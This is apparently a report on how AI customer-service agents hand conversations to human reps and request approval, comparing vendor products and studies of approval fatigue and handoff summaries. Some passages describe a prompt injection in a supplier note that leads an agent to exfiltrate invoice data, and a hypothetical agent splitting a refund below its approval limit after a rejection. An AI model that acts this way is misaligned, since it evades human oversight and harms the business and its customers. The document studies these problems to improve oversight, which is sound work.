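According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio can transfer the full history of the conversation and all relevant variables, including the last topic, the customer's own phrases, the language and every value that the developer's topics have stored. Reps see them in an engagement hub, the program they use to talk to customers.

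The list of topics is incomplete, however, because it includes only topics triggered by the customer's words, not those the AI agent reached by redirection. Suppose our customer writes that her parcel is missing. This triggers a topic called "Missing parcel", which redirects to another called "Carrier search". The list will contain only "Missing parcel", so a rep who relies on it to see what the AI agent has tried won't learn that a search is under way.

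Variables can also overwrite each other. Copilot Studio merges the values from all topics before it sends them, and if several have similar names, it uses the one defined most recently. Our customer's order has two parcels. If one topic stores "missing" under ParcelStatus for the second parcel, and a later topic stores "delivered" under the same name for the first, the rep will see only "delivered" beside her complaint that a parcel never came, and he might reasonably suspect her of lying. The developer can prevent this by giving each parcel its own variable name. Microsoft still documented both limits in May 2026.

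Copilot Studio also lets the developer attach an optional message that the rep sees but the customer doesn't. This message is a good place to mention a limit such as the ten-day search.

Some AI agents transfer nothing until a developer adds a transfer step. If a company creates its agent directly in Copilot Studio, rather than from Microsoft's Dynamics 365 Customer Service, the built-in Escalate topic lacks this step, so by default a customer who asks for a person gets only a simple message.

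Twilio, which sells software for calls and messages, sends a much shorter record. It contains the IDs of the conversation, a memory store and the customer's profile, plus any attributes the developer has added (Twilio, 2026). When the model starts the transfer, it also gives a reason why the customer needs a person. The IDs help the rep only if his software looks up what they refer to. The record has no separate fields for the ten-day limit, the promise or the identity check unless the developer adds them as attributes. For phone calls, the developer can also add a transcript to the routing steps.

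Twilio can also show the rep a summary, but the company has to opt in to the beta features described in *AI to human handoff*, one for voice and one for messaging. Twilio also tells developers to create rules that generate the summary when a conversation ends or becomes inactive. That timing is odd because the rep needs the summary during a live chat. Twilio says that reps can read it as soon as they select the incoming task, so the transfer itself may count as one of those events. I would not rely on that without testing a fast transfer with a rep already waiting.

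With Genesys, another supplier of contact-centre software, the context can depend on which rep picks up the chat. According to Genesys' *Agent Copilot supported transfer summaries*, when a virtual agent transfers a conversation, the summary is available to reps who have a licence for Agent Copilot, the company's assistant for employees, and have it configured for that queue. Genesys also lists transfers to external numbers as unsupported, which affects a shop that sends its evening calls to an outside company.

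### What summaries leave out

A rep with four open chats has little time to read a long transcript, so many products provide a summary. Each product limits what its summaries cover, and those limits change often enough that a company should check them before relying on an old manual.

Ada sells AI agents for customer service. Its *Transcript summaries* describes a summary of all the messages between the customer and the AI agent. As of June 2026, the summary included only text, not button clicks. Our customer clicked a button to say she would accept a replacement, so the summary would show only that she wants a refund.

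Another Ada help page, *Zendesk Chat Handoff usage*, describes a narrower summary that includes up to three of the customer's messages and none of the AI agent's. The summary doesn't appear if the software can't determine what the customer wants. Such a summary would omit every promise the AI agent made. Both descriptions apply to Zendesk's live chat, so a shop that uses it can't tell from the documentation which summary its reps will get. It can find out by running a test chat in which only the AI agent mentions a deadline and checking whether the summary includes it.

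Developers can also assemble a record themselves. A chapter on transfers in a book published by Manning suggests adding each message to a stored transcript as the conversation proceeds, optionally with timestamps and button clicks. The summary can then use the clicks as well as the text.

Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for customer-service staff, shows how quickly such limits go out of date. Microsoft's *View and share auto-summarized conversations* says that a rep sees a summary only if the customer has sent at least three messages. Microsoft's *Set up auto-summarization for conversations* says the summary covers only the first 7,000 characters of the transcript, a little over 1,000 words, so it leaves out the end of a long chat, where the customer may be angriest and the AI agent may have made its last promise. But Microsoft stopped supporting this feature on 16 April 2025 and now recommends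 summaries written by its Copilot assistant.

Microsoft's instructions for Copilot summaries no longer include the three-message minimum. A company can have Copilot write a summary whenever a rep joins a conversation, which is the right moment for a handoff. However, Microsoft's *Enable Copilot case and conversation summaries* warns that "Bot conversations aren't automatically included in the conversation summary." A later version keeps the warning but replaces "bot" with "AI agent".

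If the warning means what it appears to mean, it is a bigger problem than the old minimum. The rep missed the conversation with the AI agent, so a summary without it tells him little he needs. But the warning appears in the instructions for case summaries, not conversation summaries, and "automatically" suggests that a company may be able to include those conversations some other way. A test transfer would show in a few minutes whether the rep's summary includes the conversation.

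Gladly, another supplier of customer-service software, can't summarise phone calls or the content of images, according to its *Summarize Conversation With AI Summaries*. If a customer sends a photograph of a crushed parcel, the rep has to open it to see the damage. Gladly also needs at least three text contacts to produce a summary.

Even a summary with no such limits depends on what the model reads. If a model wrote one from only the six turns that the older Agentforce software typically sends it, those turns might not include our customer's first explanation.

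### What an Agentforce rep sees

In a chat, the rep gets the conversation history because the outbound flow sends it with the chat. In Salesforce's Makana guide, the administrator builds a page that shows the rep the conversation, a panel of highlights and the related contact, which is Salesforce's record of a person.

None of the three is described as a handoff summary or a list of what the AI agent did. In a set-up like Makana's, the rep would learn about the $40 refund from the chat, if the AI agent mentioned it, or from the order record, if he checked it. A company that wants the rep to have more information has to add it, for example by having the AI agent record its actions in a case before the transfer.

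The contact on the rep's page can also make a customer's identity seem more certain than it is. Before the chat starts, Makana's customers enter their name and email address in a form. If the flow finds a contact with that address, it links the contact to the customer. The rep then sees a name and perhaps a history of earlier cases, but the match is based only on an email address that someone typed.

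Makana's AI agent can also open a case without verifying the customer. To allow this, the guide tells the developer to put the linked contact's ID into an input called "Verified Customer ID". This may be acceptable for opening a case, but if a developer later showed reps that value under the same name, the reps could believe that a stranger had passed an identity check. The page should instead show which check the customer passed and when, or that the customer passed none.

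The rep seems to be in a better position when the conversation is by email. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) cites Salesforce documentation in which the rep receives the complete conversation history and replies in the same email thread. The customer and the rep therefore have the same text, but an email thread still doesn't list what the AI agent did in other systems.

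Phone calls are the least certain case. AWS's *Amazon Connect now supports AI agent assistance and summarization for Agentforce Service* (2025) announces that reps can see the interaction history and live voice transcripts inside Salesforce's software. But the AI agents in that product are Amazon's, so the announcement doesn't establish what a rep sees after a call with an Agentforce agent. A shop can find out by making a test call, giving the AI agent an order number, asking for a person and seeing whether the rep has to ask for the number again.

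Salesforce offers an AI-written summary, but it can come too late for a handoff. In a Salesforce training example, a rep solves a problem with a customer's solar panels, ends the chat and then clicks a button to get a draft of the summary, issue and resolution. This will help the next employee who opens the case, but not a rep who has just taken over from an AI agent.

### How a restriction becomes a suggestion

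A summary can mention a restriction and still weaken it. If "Do not refund before the carrier's search ends" becomes "the carrier is still looking into it," the summary describes the same situation, but the rep can't tell from it that he mustn't issue a refund yet.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of loss in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. Their handoffs were between AI agents, with no people involved, and all the tasks were artificial. In one, a company wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the required security approval is missing. Each run had three steps:

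1. A reviewing model with access to the full policy identified the restriction. The analysis includes only runs where it did so correctly.
2. A model wrote a handoff text, under conditions that varied from run to run.
3. Another model read the text, without access to the full policy, and chose an action.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The permissions never changed during a run, so any weakening came from the handoff text.

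| How the restriction reached the last model | Runs | Text kept the restriction in force | Model chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 120 | 100% | 0% |
| Placed behind a deadline ("deadline assimilation") | 120 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Reworded in an "ownership summary" | 120 | 65.8% | 30.8% |
| Missing approval left for the next model to deal with | 120 | 23.3% | 60.8% |
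| Summarised repeatedly | 72 | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Shortened, with its structure kept | 72 | 72.2% | 0% |

The figure of 65.8 per cent (79 of 120 runs) is based on the text, not on what the next model did with it. The researchers produced it by combining the writing model's own labels with a search for key phrases. Five other models then judged 240 of the texts without knowing how each was produced, and their majority verdict matched the original rating about 93 per cent of the time. This is reassuring, although the judges were all models rather than people.

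Repeated summarising weakened the restriction in nearly every text, but the last model chose the forbidden action in fewer than a third of those runs. When the text left the next model to deal with the missing approval, fewer texts lost the restriction, but about twice as many runs ended in the forbidden action. A company that checks only whether its AI agents behaved correctly could therefore miss a poor handoff that happened to do no harm.

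Sun and colleagues designed the conditions to put pressure on the restriction, so these percentages don't predict how often a rep will make a forbidden refund. They also told the last model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, and some of the forbidden actions resulted from that instruction. A rep who has worked at the shop for a year would probably remember the ten-day search even if the summary understated it. A new rep, or one at an outside company, is closer to the model in the experiment, because he may know only what he reads in the summary.

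Sun and colleagues took 64 handoff texts, most of which had lost the restriction on an action, and had models act on each one twice. The models chose the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. They no longer chose it after the researchers added four facts to each text: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can give permission, and what the reader may do in the meantime.

The explicit stop was the most important of the four facts. Without it, the models recognised the restriction in only 40.6 per cent of runs and chose the forbidden action in 7 per cent. When the researchers omitted any one of the other three facts, recognition stayed above 90 per cent and the models never chose the forbidden action. In a separate comparison, adding only the stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, whereas adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4 per cent. By analogy,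 a note that the search isn't finished may do little to prevent a refund unless it also includes an instruction not to issue one.

An instruction to check for authorisation at the moment of action also helped, cutting forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent even though the text was still damaged. The shop could similarly have its payment system check the search date before any refund for a missing parcel. This would protect the shop's money, but the rep would still have to explain a refusal to the customer without knowing the reason for it.

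### Context that arrives but isn't understood

The rep may receive a complete record and still not take it in. Manuals provide little evidence on this point. Zhu and colleagues examined the handoff documentation for three products: Copilot Studio, Agentforce by email, and Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom that can add a summary for the employee who takes over. In each case, they found that the documented example showed context being transferred but didn't establish that the recipient had understood it.

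Blaming the suppliers too much for this would be unfair, since a manual describes what the software does. But a company that reads "full context" in a brochure may assume that its reps will know what is going on, and the documentation contains no evidence that they will.

Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a handover before relying on it. The people taking over should explain what they are now responsible for, apply what they have been told and name the questions that remain open. The proposal is for teams that take over long-running work, and the researchers examined it only through hypothetical cases. They warn that repeating something back correctly doesn't prove full understanding. No shop could put a rep through this exercise for every chat, but the rep could do a small part of it.

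Hospitals have measured a similar loss at shift changes, when the outgoing doctor hands each patient over to the incoming one and a forgotten test result can harm a patient. The I-PASS programme gives these handoffs a fixed structure. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates what they have heard.

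*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared nine children's hospitals before and after they introduced the program. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The hospitals weren't assigned at random, so other changes during the study may have contributed to the fall in errors, which was statistically clear at only six of the nine. But harm that better communication couldn't have prevented hardly changed, which makes it more likely that the programme was responsible. In a follow-up at 32 hospitals, published in 2023, Starmer and colleagues found that reported harm linked to handoffs fell by 47 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the first study's because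 it relied on doctors' own reports.

The percentages don't carry over to customer service. The hospitals introduced training, observation and feedback along with the structure, so the effect of the restating alone is unknown. The outgoing doctor is also in the room and can correct a mistake, whereas the AI agent has left the chat. A rep with three other customers waiting also doesn't have two and a half quiet minutes for a handoff.

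The structure is easier to borrow. A loose summary tends to omit the action list and the contingency plan, but software can fill in the same headings every time. The restating can work too, with the customer in place of the outgoing doctor. If the rep begins by telling her how he understands the problem, she can correct him at once. But she can't correct him about a limit she has never heard of, and a dishonest customer could "correct" him in her own favour, so the rep should check anything that affects money against the order record.

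### Two records of the same refund

Suppose the rep who accepts our customer's chat on Wednesday at 3:02 p.m. may refund up to $2,000, and that he sees this summary:

> The customer is upset about a missing parcel and wants a $1,840 refund. The carrier is looking into it. She has asked to speak to someone.

Every sentence is true. He sees an angry customer, a missing parcel and an amount within his limit, so he apologises and refunds $1,840. The shop has now paid the $40 delivery charge twice and refunded the parcel a week before its policy allows. If the warehouse then sends the replacement the AI agent requested, and the carrier finds the original on Friday, the customer will have both parcels as well as her money.

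A more cautious rep would do less damage but might annoy her more. He asks for her order number and makes her confirm her identity again and explain the problem a third time. Then he finds the ten-day rule and tells her to wait until next Wednesday. He doesn't offer a replacement, because he can't tell from the summary that she would take one, and nobody writes to her on Thursday.

A good handoff record for the same chat might look like this:

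| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Do not do yet | Do not refund parcel 2. |
| What has to happen first | The carrier's search must end. It is due to finish next Wednesday. |
| Who can make an exception | The refunds supervisor |
| What you can offer now | A replacement |
| What the customer wants | $1,840 for parcel 2 of 2. She clicked that she would accept a replacement. |
| Already done | Refunded the $40 delivery charge today at 2:54 p.m. |
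| Unfinished | Asked the warehouse at 2:57 p.m. to set aside a replacement. No answer yet. |
| Promised | "You will have an answer by 5 p.m. on Thursday." |
| Identity | Entered the code sent to the email address on her account at 2:50 p.m. |
| Reason for transfer | Asked for a person after explaining the problem twice |

The first four entries are the facts that Sun and colleagues restored. The stop comes first so that a hurried rep will see it. Manning's chapter recommends recording the task attempted, what happened just before the transfer and the likely reason for the transfer. Those three items are a sensible minimum, but a record limited to them could still leave out the ten-day rule and the promise.

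With this record, the rep can start by telling her that he knows her second parcel is missing, that the carrier has until next Wednesday to find it, and that he can send a replacement now if she still wants one. She doesn't have to explain anything again. If she says yes, he checks the AI agent's request with the warehouse before placing an order, so that only one replacement goes out. If she wants the money instead, he asks the supervisor about an exception for the remaining $1,800. Either way, he knows she expects to hear from someone by Thursday at five.

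Software should fill in as much of the record as it can. The shop's systems already record the refund, the request to the warehouse, the button click and the identity check, and the ten-day rule is a fixed policy, so no model has to write those entries. A model is needed to record what the customer wants and anything the AI agent promised. It is safer to copy promises word for word, as in the table, because a paraphrase could turn "will" into "should".

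To test the record before launch, the shop could show ten reps the short summary and ten others the full record for 30 seconds each, then ask what they would do next. If several reps with the full record say they would still refund the parcel, they had the information but the layout didn't make it clear, and the shop should change the layout before adding more text.

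## What the approver of an action does not see

When an AI agent asks for approval, it stays in the conversation and keeps everything it knows, but the person who decides wasn't in the chat. The approver may see only the name of a function, the values the model filled in and perhaps a sentence explaining why the action is right. The same model whose judgement the approver is supposed to check wrote that sentence. A rep who receives a poor handoff summary can at least scroll up or ask the customer, but an approver often can't do either.

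*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists what an approver has to keep in mind at each decision, including the AI agent's goals, its plan, what it has already done and what could go wrong. It argues that current interfaces don't help approvers do this. The paper is mainly about people who oversee an AI agent they are using themselves. An employee who approves refunds starts with even less context, because he didn't set the task and may have been deciding about a different customer 30 seconds earlier.

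### The refund request and its missing history

Suppose that on Wednesday afternoon the shop's AI agent keeps the chat about the missing parcel and asks an employee to approve the refund. He sees this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | issue_refund |
| Order | 48213, parcel 2 |
| Amount | $1,840.00 |
| Note from the AI agent | "Parcel not received. Customer requests full refund." |

The order exists and the amount is what the customer asked for. An employee with 20 similar requests waiting would probably approve it. Several facts could change his mind:

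| What the request leaves out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The AI agent refunded the $40 delivery charge at 2:54 p.m. | The shop can owe her at most $1,800 more. |
| The carrier's ten-day search ends next Wednesday. | The shop's policy is to wait until then. |
| The carrier scanned the parcel at a pickup shop this morning. | She may be able to collect it today. |
| She clicked that she would accept a replacement. | The shop can help her without a refund. |
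| The AI agent has asked the warehouse for a replacement. | If both requests succeed, she gets the goods and the money. |

The AI agent may not know about the scan either, if it last checked the carrier's records on Tuesday. Even a complete account of what it knows would then omit the most useful fact. The approver may miss the warehouse request for a different reason. If one employee approves refunds and another approves replacements, each sees a reasonable request but not the one the other is reviewing.

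*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user tells an AI agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. An approver can recognise the violation only if they know how the agent made the file.

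Some approval requests don't make clear what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 failure reports and counts 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A shop would have the same problem with an action called "resolve_case" that issued a refund, closed the case and sent an email.

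### What current products ask and show

In their 2026 survey of how people take part in AI agents' security decisions, Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 products in use in April asked for approval while the agent was running. They compared what the person approves, how fine-grained the approval is, which replies the person can give and how much the person sees.

Many of the products in the table are for programmers. Claude Code, Codex, Devin, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot are coding agents, and LangChain and Microsoft Agent Framework are toolkits for building agents.

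| Design choice | Common practice | Other practices |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or call | A plan (Devin), or a wider set of permissions (Codex, Gemini CLI) |
| How finely | Each command separately | Each tool, each plan, or once for the whole session |
| Which replies are possible | Yes, no or "always allow" | Editing the values first (LangChain), or adding comments (Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework) |
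| How much the person sees | A bare question or the raw command | The old and new text of a file (Claude Code), an explanation of the risk (Gemini CLI), or a summary that expands (GitHub Copilot) |

Approvers tend to see the most information in the less common kinds of approval. Someone who approves a file edit can compare the old and new versions, and someone who approves a plan can read the plan. But someone who approves a single command, which is the usual case, often sees only one line.

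"Always allow" saves a programmer from repeatedly confirming the same harmless command, but each click permanently widens what the AI agent can do alone. On a refund request, one click could remove the approval rule, so the shop shouldn't offer that button. Editing is more useful here because an employee who knows about the $40 can change the amount to $1,800 instead of rejecting the request.

A programmer who approves a command usually gave the AI agent its task and can often tell what the command does. The shop's employee didn't give the task, so a one-line prompt like a coding tool's would probably leave out information he needs.

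### The evidence on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in an approver's attention when requests are frequent and mostly harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97 per cent.

These rates don't prove that anyone is tired, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of the commands if 97 per cent were harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they do object to some things, but people can also dislike a plan that is safe.

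The later article reports a more informative, controlled study, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research company, to work on a coding task. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. The share was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

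The testers worked in a test environment, so they risked less than an employee with real customers would. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. The company also published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automatic check.

Even so, the early figure worries me more than the decline. About 83 per cent of testers missed the dangerous command early in the session, before fatigue had much time to build up. Some may have expected every prompt to be harmless and others may not have understood the command, problems that more breaks wouldn't fix.

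*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower change in field data from 11,429 reviews by 400 programmers, who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Between the earliest and latest tenth, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments per review fell by 22 per cent.

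In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8 per cent in January 2025 to 29.1 per cent in June, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about all code. But the AI agents received updates that year, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. They interpret the fall in comments as a sign of declining scrutiny, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. That is plausible, but better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments.

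### A model of limited attention

If attention runs out, a company could make its AI agent less safe by asking for more approvals. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a computer model. It is not a study of people. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C* and then gets steadily worse. After *ℓ* requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

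max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly. The chance of a correct judgement falls to 60 per cent by the 45th request and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onward. Turan applied this simulated reviewer to 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Software scored the risk of each action, and the simulation varied how many actions went to the reviewer.

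| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As more actions are sent to the reviewer, oversight first becomes more useful, because the software approves fewer dangerous actions by itself, and then less useful, because the reviewer tires. Turan acknowledges that this shape follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The formula also assumes that attention never recovers. If real attention fell more slowly or recovered after a rest, the safest share of actions to send for review would be higher and could be all of them.

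The percentages therefore don't show how many refunds an employee can review. If the shop's employee has 30 overnight refunds to check at 9 a.m. and a capacity of 25, his chance of catching a bad refund when he reaches the thirtieth is 90 per cent under the formula. With a capacity of ten, it is 60 per cent. The shop can't choose between these figures without testing its own employees, for instance by adding a few refunds it knows are wrong, which the software won't pay even if someone approves them.

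### Does asking less often help?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that sending fewer requests is an adequate remedy for fatigue. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as answering emails and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

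One group had to decide on all 18 requests and approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven excessive requests, because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. This group approved 46.1 per cent of the excessive requests, so having fewer decisions to make did not make people stricter. However, the whole set of decisions took only about two minutes, so there was little fatigue to relieve.

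A third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The average number of requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6 per cent in the first group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan didn't test that explanation and recruited some of this group later than the others.

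Some people may have meant to approve these actions. In the first group, 88 per cent let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but it would do little harm. The low blocking rate therefore overstates how often people were careless.

A shop should stop requesting approval for actions that no sensible employee would reject, and keep requesting it where the employee's knowledge could change the result. Software can do some of this sorting. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But in an earlier test on 52 real cases where a coding agent had gone too far, the check missed 17 per cent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a refund of $1,840 could reasonably be reviewed the same way.

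### Better evidence in the request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the contents of a request matter. They divided 80 volunteers equally among four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
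| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and every earlier step, in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. Organising the facts better may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions whether or not the screen linked the facts.

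People took about twice as long to decide with the better evidence as with the short description, and they rejected a few more harmless actions. Real approvers may do worse than these volunteers, because in a shop far fewer than half the requests are bad and an employee may stop expecting to find one.

A better refund request could follow the linked version. Its main statement could be "This payment would bring refunds for parcel 2 to $1,880. The customer paid $1,840, including delivery," with links below it to the payment record, the refund policy and the carrier's latest scan. The study didn't separate the effect of the links from that of the statement, so it is safer to put the decisive facts on the first screen than to rely on a busy employee to click.

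### Who writes the summary

In Hossain and colleagues' design, separate software writes the statement from a record of the AI agent's actions, without using the agent's own account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the software records which earlier files the agent read, so an approver can find out, for example, that report.csv came from the raw invoices. For the refund, an equivalent program would add up the order's payments and look for unfinished requests.

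Anthropic applies a similar principle to the automatic check in Claude Code. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might argue that "the user implicitly approved it earlier". Adding the agent's messages and the results of its calls made the check worse at detecting actions that went too far. This evidence is about a model, but Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The employee should therefore see the records before the AI agent's note.

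Removing the note altogether would go too far. The customer may have told only the AI agent that she needed the goods for a wedding on Saturday, which would make a replacement next week useless. Quoting her words and marking them as her claim would preserve this information without making it look like a checked fact.

Software that summarises records can also be wrong. In a separate test with 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' program detected 107, reported incomplete evidence for six and missed seven. An approver who trusts the summary could miss those seven too. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people notice false summaries. They recommend showing missing evidence as missing. If the carrier's system is down, for example, the request should show that no scan data is available, because an approver could take a blank space to mean that nothing is wrong.

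### Requiring a reason

A company can also make the employee give a reason before he approves. Requiring a reason fits Mitchell and colleagues' recommendation to add friction at carefully chosen points, but none of the experiments above tested it. A text box only ensures that he types something, and by the tenth refund he may be pasting "Approved per policy" into every box.

A question about the order record would be harder to answer without reading that record. The shop could require the employee to select the rule that allows the refund, from choices including "carrier's search finished" and "exception by supervisor". Neither would apply to our customer on Wednesday, and the employee might notice that before clicking. This would be worth the extra time for $1,840 but perhaps not for $510. The shop could compare a sample of the chosen reasons with the order records to check whether employees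 were reading the records.

A reason for rejecting a request has a further use, because the AI agent has to continue the conversation afterwards.

### What comes back after a "no"

Suppose the employee finds the scan from the pickup shop and clicks "Reject". The paused run resumes, and the AI agent receives only the message that a person refused the refund. The message doesn't show whether the amount was too high, the request came too early or the employee suspected fraud. The customer doesn't learn that her parcel is waiting nearby, although that is why the employee refused the refund and knowing it would solve her problem.

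With so little information, the AI agent may propose the same refund again, try a smaller one, or give the customer a plausible but false reason. Even without malicious intent, a model that treats the refusal as an obstacle could split the refund into amounts below its $500 limit.

When the automatic check in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get round the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's software stops the agent and brings in a person. The shop could copy the limit on repeated attempts, but its AI agent also needs something to tell the customer. A useful rejection might contain these entries:

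| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Rejected for now |
| Reason | The carrier scanned parcel 2 at a pickup shop this morning. |
| Do not do | Do not refund parcel 2, in full or in parts. |
| When to ask again | If the pickup shop can't find the parcel, or when the search ends next Wednesday |
| What to offer now | The pickup shop's address and opening hours |
| What to tell the customer | "The carrier's records show your parcel at a pickup shop. Here is where to collect it." |

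The employee shouldn't have to write all this. He could choose "parcel located" from a short menu, and the software could fill in the rest from the carrier's record and the shop's policy. If he suspects that the customer is lying, he needs a separate field to record this that the AI agent never receives, because the agent might repeat the accusation to her.

The software should also distinguish a rejection from a request that nobody answered. If an AI agent receives a refusal when time runs out, as in Creatio's delegated approval, it might tell a customer that the shop has turned down her refund even though no employee has looked at it. If the software returned "expired" instead, the agent could apologise for the delay and send the request to someone else.

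Even an approval can reach the AI agent with information missing. If the employee changes $1,840 to $1,800 before approving the payment, the agent needs the new amount and the reason for the change. Otherwise it may tell the customer that $1,840 is on its way, and she will get back in touch when $1,800 arrives.

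## Consulting a person without a transfer, and using both safeguards

An employee who rejects a refund can at most send the AI agent a reason and some instructions. Some products let employees help earlier, before the AI agent has proposed an action. In this kind of consultation, the employee advises or instructs the AI agent, which continues to handle the conversation. Other products let a supervisor watch live chats and step in only when one goes wrong. Neither arrangement necessarily stops an action before it runs.

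### Watching live chats

Salesforce's screen for supervisors lists the active chats between AI agents and customers. An administrator can give the AI agent an action called Raise Flag for Supervisor and describe in ordinary language when to use it, for example when a customer requests a refund or sounds frustrated. UnofficialSF describes an airline customer who is annoyed that his fare doesn't include a checked bag. The supervisor opens the flagged chat, sees that the AI agent can sell him a checked bag and doesn't intervene. If his frustration had triggered a transfer, he would have waited for a rep even though the AI agent could already help him.

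The AI agent apparently keeps working after it raises a flag, so a refund could go out before the supervisor opens the transcript. AWS recommends a similar approach for medium-risk actions, which go ahead with an operator's knowledge, but it recommends explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. By that standard, the agent can flag an annoyed passenger and keep working, but it needs approval before it issues a refund of $1,840.

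A flag also depends on the AI agent noticing the trouble, which it may have caused. According to Google Cloud's *User guide*, Google's tool for phone calls instead scans every conversation for signs such as negative sentiment and shows supervisors only the ones that meet the company's criteria. Supervisors have less to read, but they never see a call that the criteria miss. Salesforce's list includes unflagged chats, but a supervisor who spent 20 seconds on each of 100 chats would need about 33 minutes.

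Salesforce gives supervisors more ways to help a rep than to help an AI agent. Salesforce's training unit *Empower Your Team with Real-Time Supervision* describes a supervisor sending tips to a rep who has raised a flag, while the rep carries on with the customer. For an AI agent's chat, Salesforce describes only watching and transferring. A supervisor who spots one wrong sentence about return postage may therefore have to transfer the whole conversation to correct it.

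### Giving the AI agent advice

ASAPP, which sells AI agents for customer service, documents a full consultation. ASAPP's *Human in the Loop* describes these steps:

1. The developer's instructions tell the AI agent when to ask for help. It calls a function with the type of request and a question.
2. The request goes to a queue of employees who act as helpers. The helper sees the transcript, a summary and, if the customer has proved her identity, her details.
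3. The helper answers, asks for more information from the customer, or transfers the chat to a rep.
4. The AI agent uses the answer to continue the conversation.

If no helper takes the request within 60 seconds, or a helper takes it but doesn't answer within 300 seconds, the customer goes to a rep. A company can change both limits. With the defaults, a customer could wait about six minutes, get no advice, and then join another queue.

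The shop's $500 rule should still hold the refund after a consultation, because a helper's advice to the AI agent is not approval of an action. If a helper writes "refund the missing parcel", the AI agent still has to fill in the amount, and it might include the $40 delivery charge it has already refunded. ASAPP suggests its helpers for financial transactions that need approval, so a buyer should check that the software blocks the transaction until the helper answers and that the values can't change afterwards.

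In a stricter setting, a helper reviews every message before the customer sees it. ASAPP promises that customers in its *Approver Mode* "always receive a human-verified message", but by default the software approves a message after 30 seconds if the helper is inactive, so customers can receive messages that nobody has verified. A company that uses this mode to prevent false promises should ask whether the timer can transfer the chat instead.

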